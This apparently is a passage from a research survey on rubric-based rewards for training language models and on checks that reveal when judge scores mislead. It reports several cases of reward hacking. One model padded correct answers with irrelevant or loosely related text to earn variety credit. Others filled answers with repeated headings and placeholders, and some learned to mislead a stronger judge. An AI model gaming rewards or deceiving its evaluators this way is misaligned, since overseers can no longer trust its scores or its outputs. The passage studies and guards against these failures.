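The evidence from mathematics is weaker. In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) report 39.1% accuracy with unconditional credit for reasoning and 45.7% with credit conditional on a correct answer. They trained on 105 of their 151 problems, leaving 46 for testing, so the difference is about three problems. Most of the answers were proofs, and a language model decided whether they were correct, so the condition was only as reliable as that model's judgments.

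This kind of reward still gives credit for a right answer reached by a bad method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only final answers teaches models to guess and then verify, though it doesn't test this with a training experiment. *SAIL-RL* (2025) multiplies the outcome by the reasoning score, so a lucky guess loses its credit too. But a judge that misreads sound reasoning can then cancel the credit for a right answer.

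A model can also answer correctly and then exploit the rest of the reward. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) rewarded a model for both correctness and variety on school mathematics problems. The model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text, which made its responses more varied. When the researchers gave credit for variety only to text related to the question, the model added superficially related text. The incentive to do this is greater when correctness is a small part of the reward. In *StructReward* (2026), a correct answer adds 0.25 to the reward, and its reasoning can add up to 0.86 more.

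The conditional reward also gives no credit for a nearly correct solution, so the model learns little from problems it always fails. It can't be used for medical advice, or for most other work graded by rubric, because there is no test to pass.

### Checking a rubric before relying on it

Since none of these methods removes the problem, a grader also needs ways to find out when a score has become misleading.

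| Check | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with known answers | High scores for wrong answers | Padding and poor advice on open questions |
| Hold back some criteria | Gains limited to the criteria used in training | Faults that the whole list omits |
| Have answers judged without the rubric | Faults that no criterion covers | Faults that the judge doesn't notice or likes |
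| Use a judge from another model family | Credit that only the training judge gives | Omissions from the rubric and errors that both judges make |
| Track length and false claims | Padding and added errors | Short answers that leave out the key advice |

Graders should repeat these checks on answers from several stages of training, because the untrained model's answers can't show what the model will later learn to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and probability-based gap can help graders decide when to look more closely.

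Held-out criteria have to stay hidden for the whole run. Dropout doesn't achieve this, because every criterion eventually returns. The medical model trained with dropout hiding half the criteria still scored 97.6% on the full rubric when graded by the training judge, compared with 98.0% without dropout. Near-duplicate criteria should also be kept on the same side of the split, or the held-out ones will test the same things that training rewarded.

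Length is the easiest thing to track, and tracking it would have shown that the gain from the human-written rubrics in Rezaei and colleagues' experiment depended on longer answers. Counting false claims is more informative but much slower, since someone has to check each claim, and a language model that does the checking can miss errors too.

In Fan and Yoon's deletion test, a grader removes the content that a criterion requires and checks whether the judge still gives credit. The test is a useful addition because, like the edit test for weighted sums, it needs no training run.

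These methods differ a lot in how much extra computation they need. Dropout needs no extra verdicts, and *Rubric Armor* makes its repairs once per question, while drawing criteria from comparisons requires more model calls at every step. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only every 20 steps because it costs at least 20 times as much as the training judge. Even at that rate, having it grade as many answers as one training step produces would roughly double the total cost of judging.

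### When the stronger judge is wrong too

When one language model checks another, both may make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of judges from different companies were substantially correlated, so using a different model family doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their stronger judge isn't ground truth. They can rule out constant strictness as the reason its scores fell, but not a bias that depends on the kind of answer. For instance, a judge that marks down repeated headings would give lower scores as the model used more of them, even if the content stayed just as good.

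Faults that both judges share cause the opposite error. If both accept vague advice in place of a specific dose, both scores rise as the model's answers become vaguer, and the gap between the scores stays small. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the scores are reliable, though a widening one is a good reason to investigate. This is more than a theoretical worry, because Liu and colleagues found that some models learned to mislead a much stronger judge.

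Evidence that doesn't depend on a judge helps settle such cases. For example, late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the maximum length and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists, so it was clear that something had gone wrong.

Human verdicts are the other safeguard, and they matter most on specialist questions. Rezaei and colleagues compared several model judges with people on 1,000 prompts and found the judges less reliable on expert questions, with an average score of 0.77, than on general ones, with an average of 0.81. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

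Experts can estimate how often a judge gives undeserved credit by checking a sample. Suppose they check 200 randomly chosen criteria for which the judge gave credit, each from a different answer produced late in training. If they reject the credit for 20% of them, the true share of undeserved credit is probably between about 14% and 26%. That is precise enough to distinguish a usable judge from one like GPT-4o-mini. Late in training, the stronger judge rejected more than 40% of the credit GPT-4o-mini gave in medicine.
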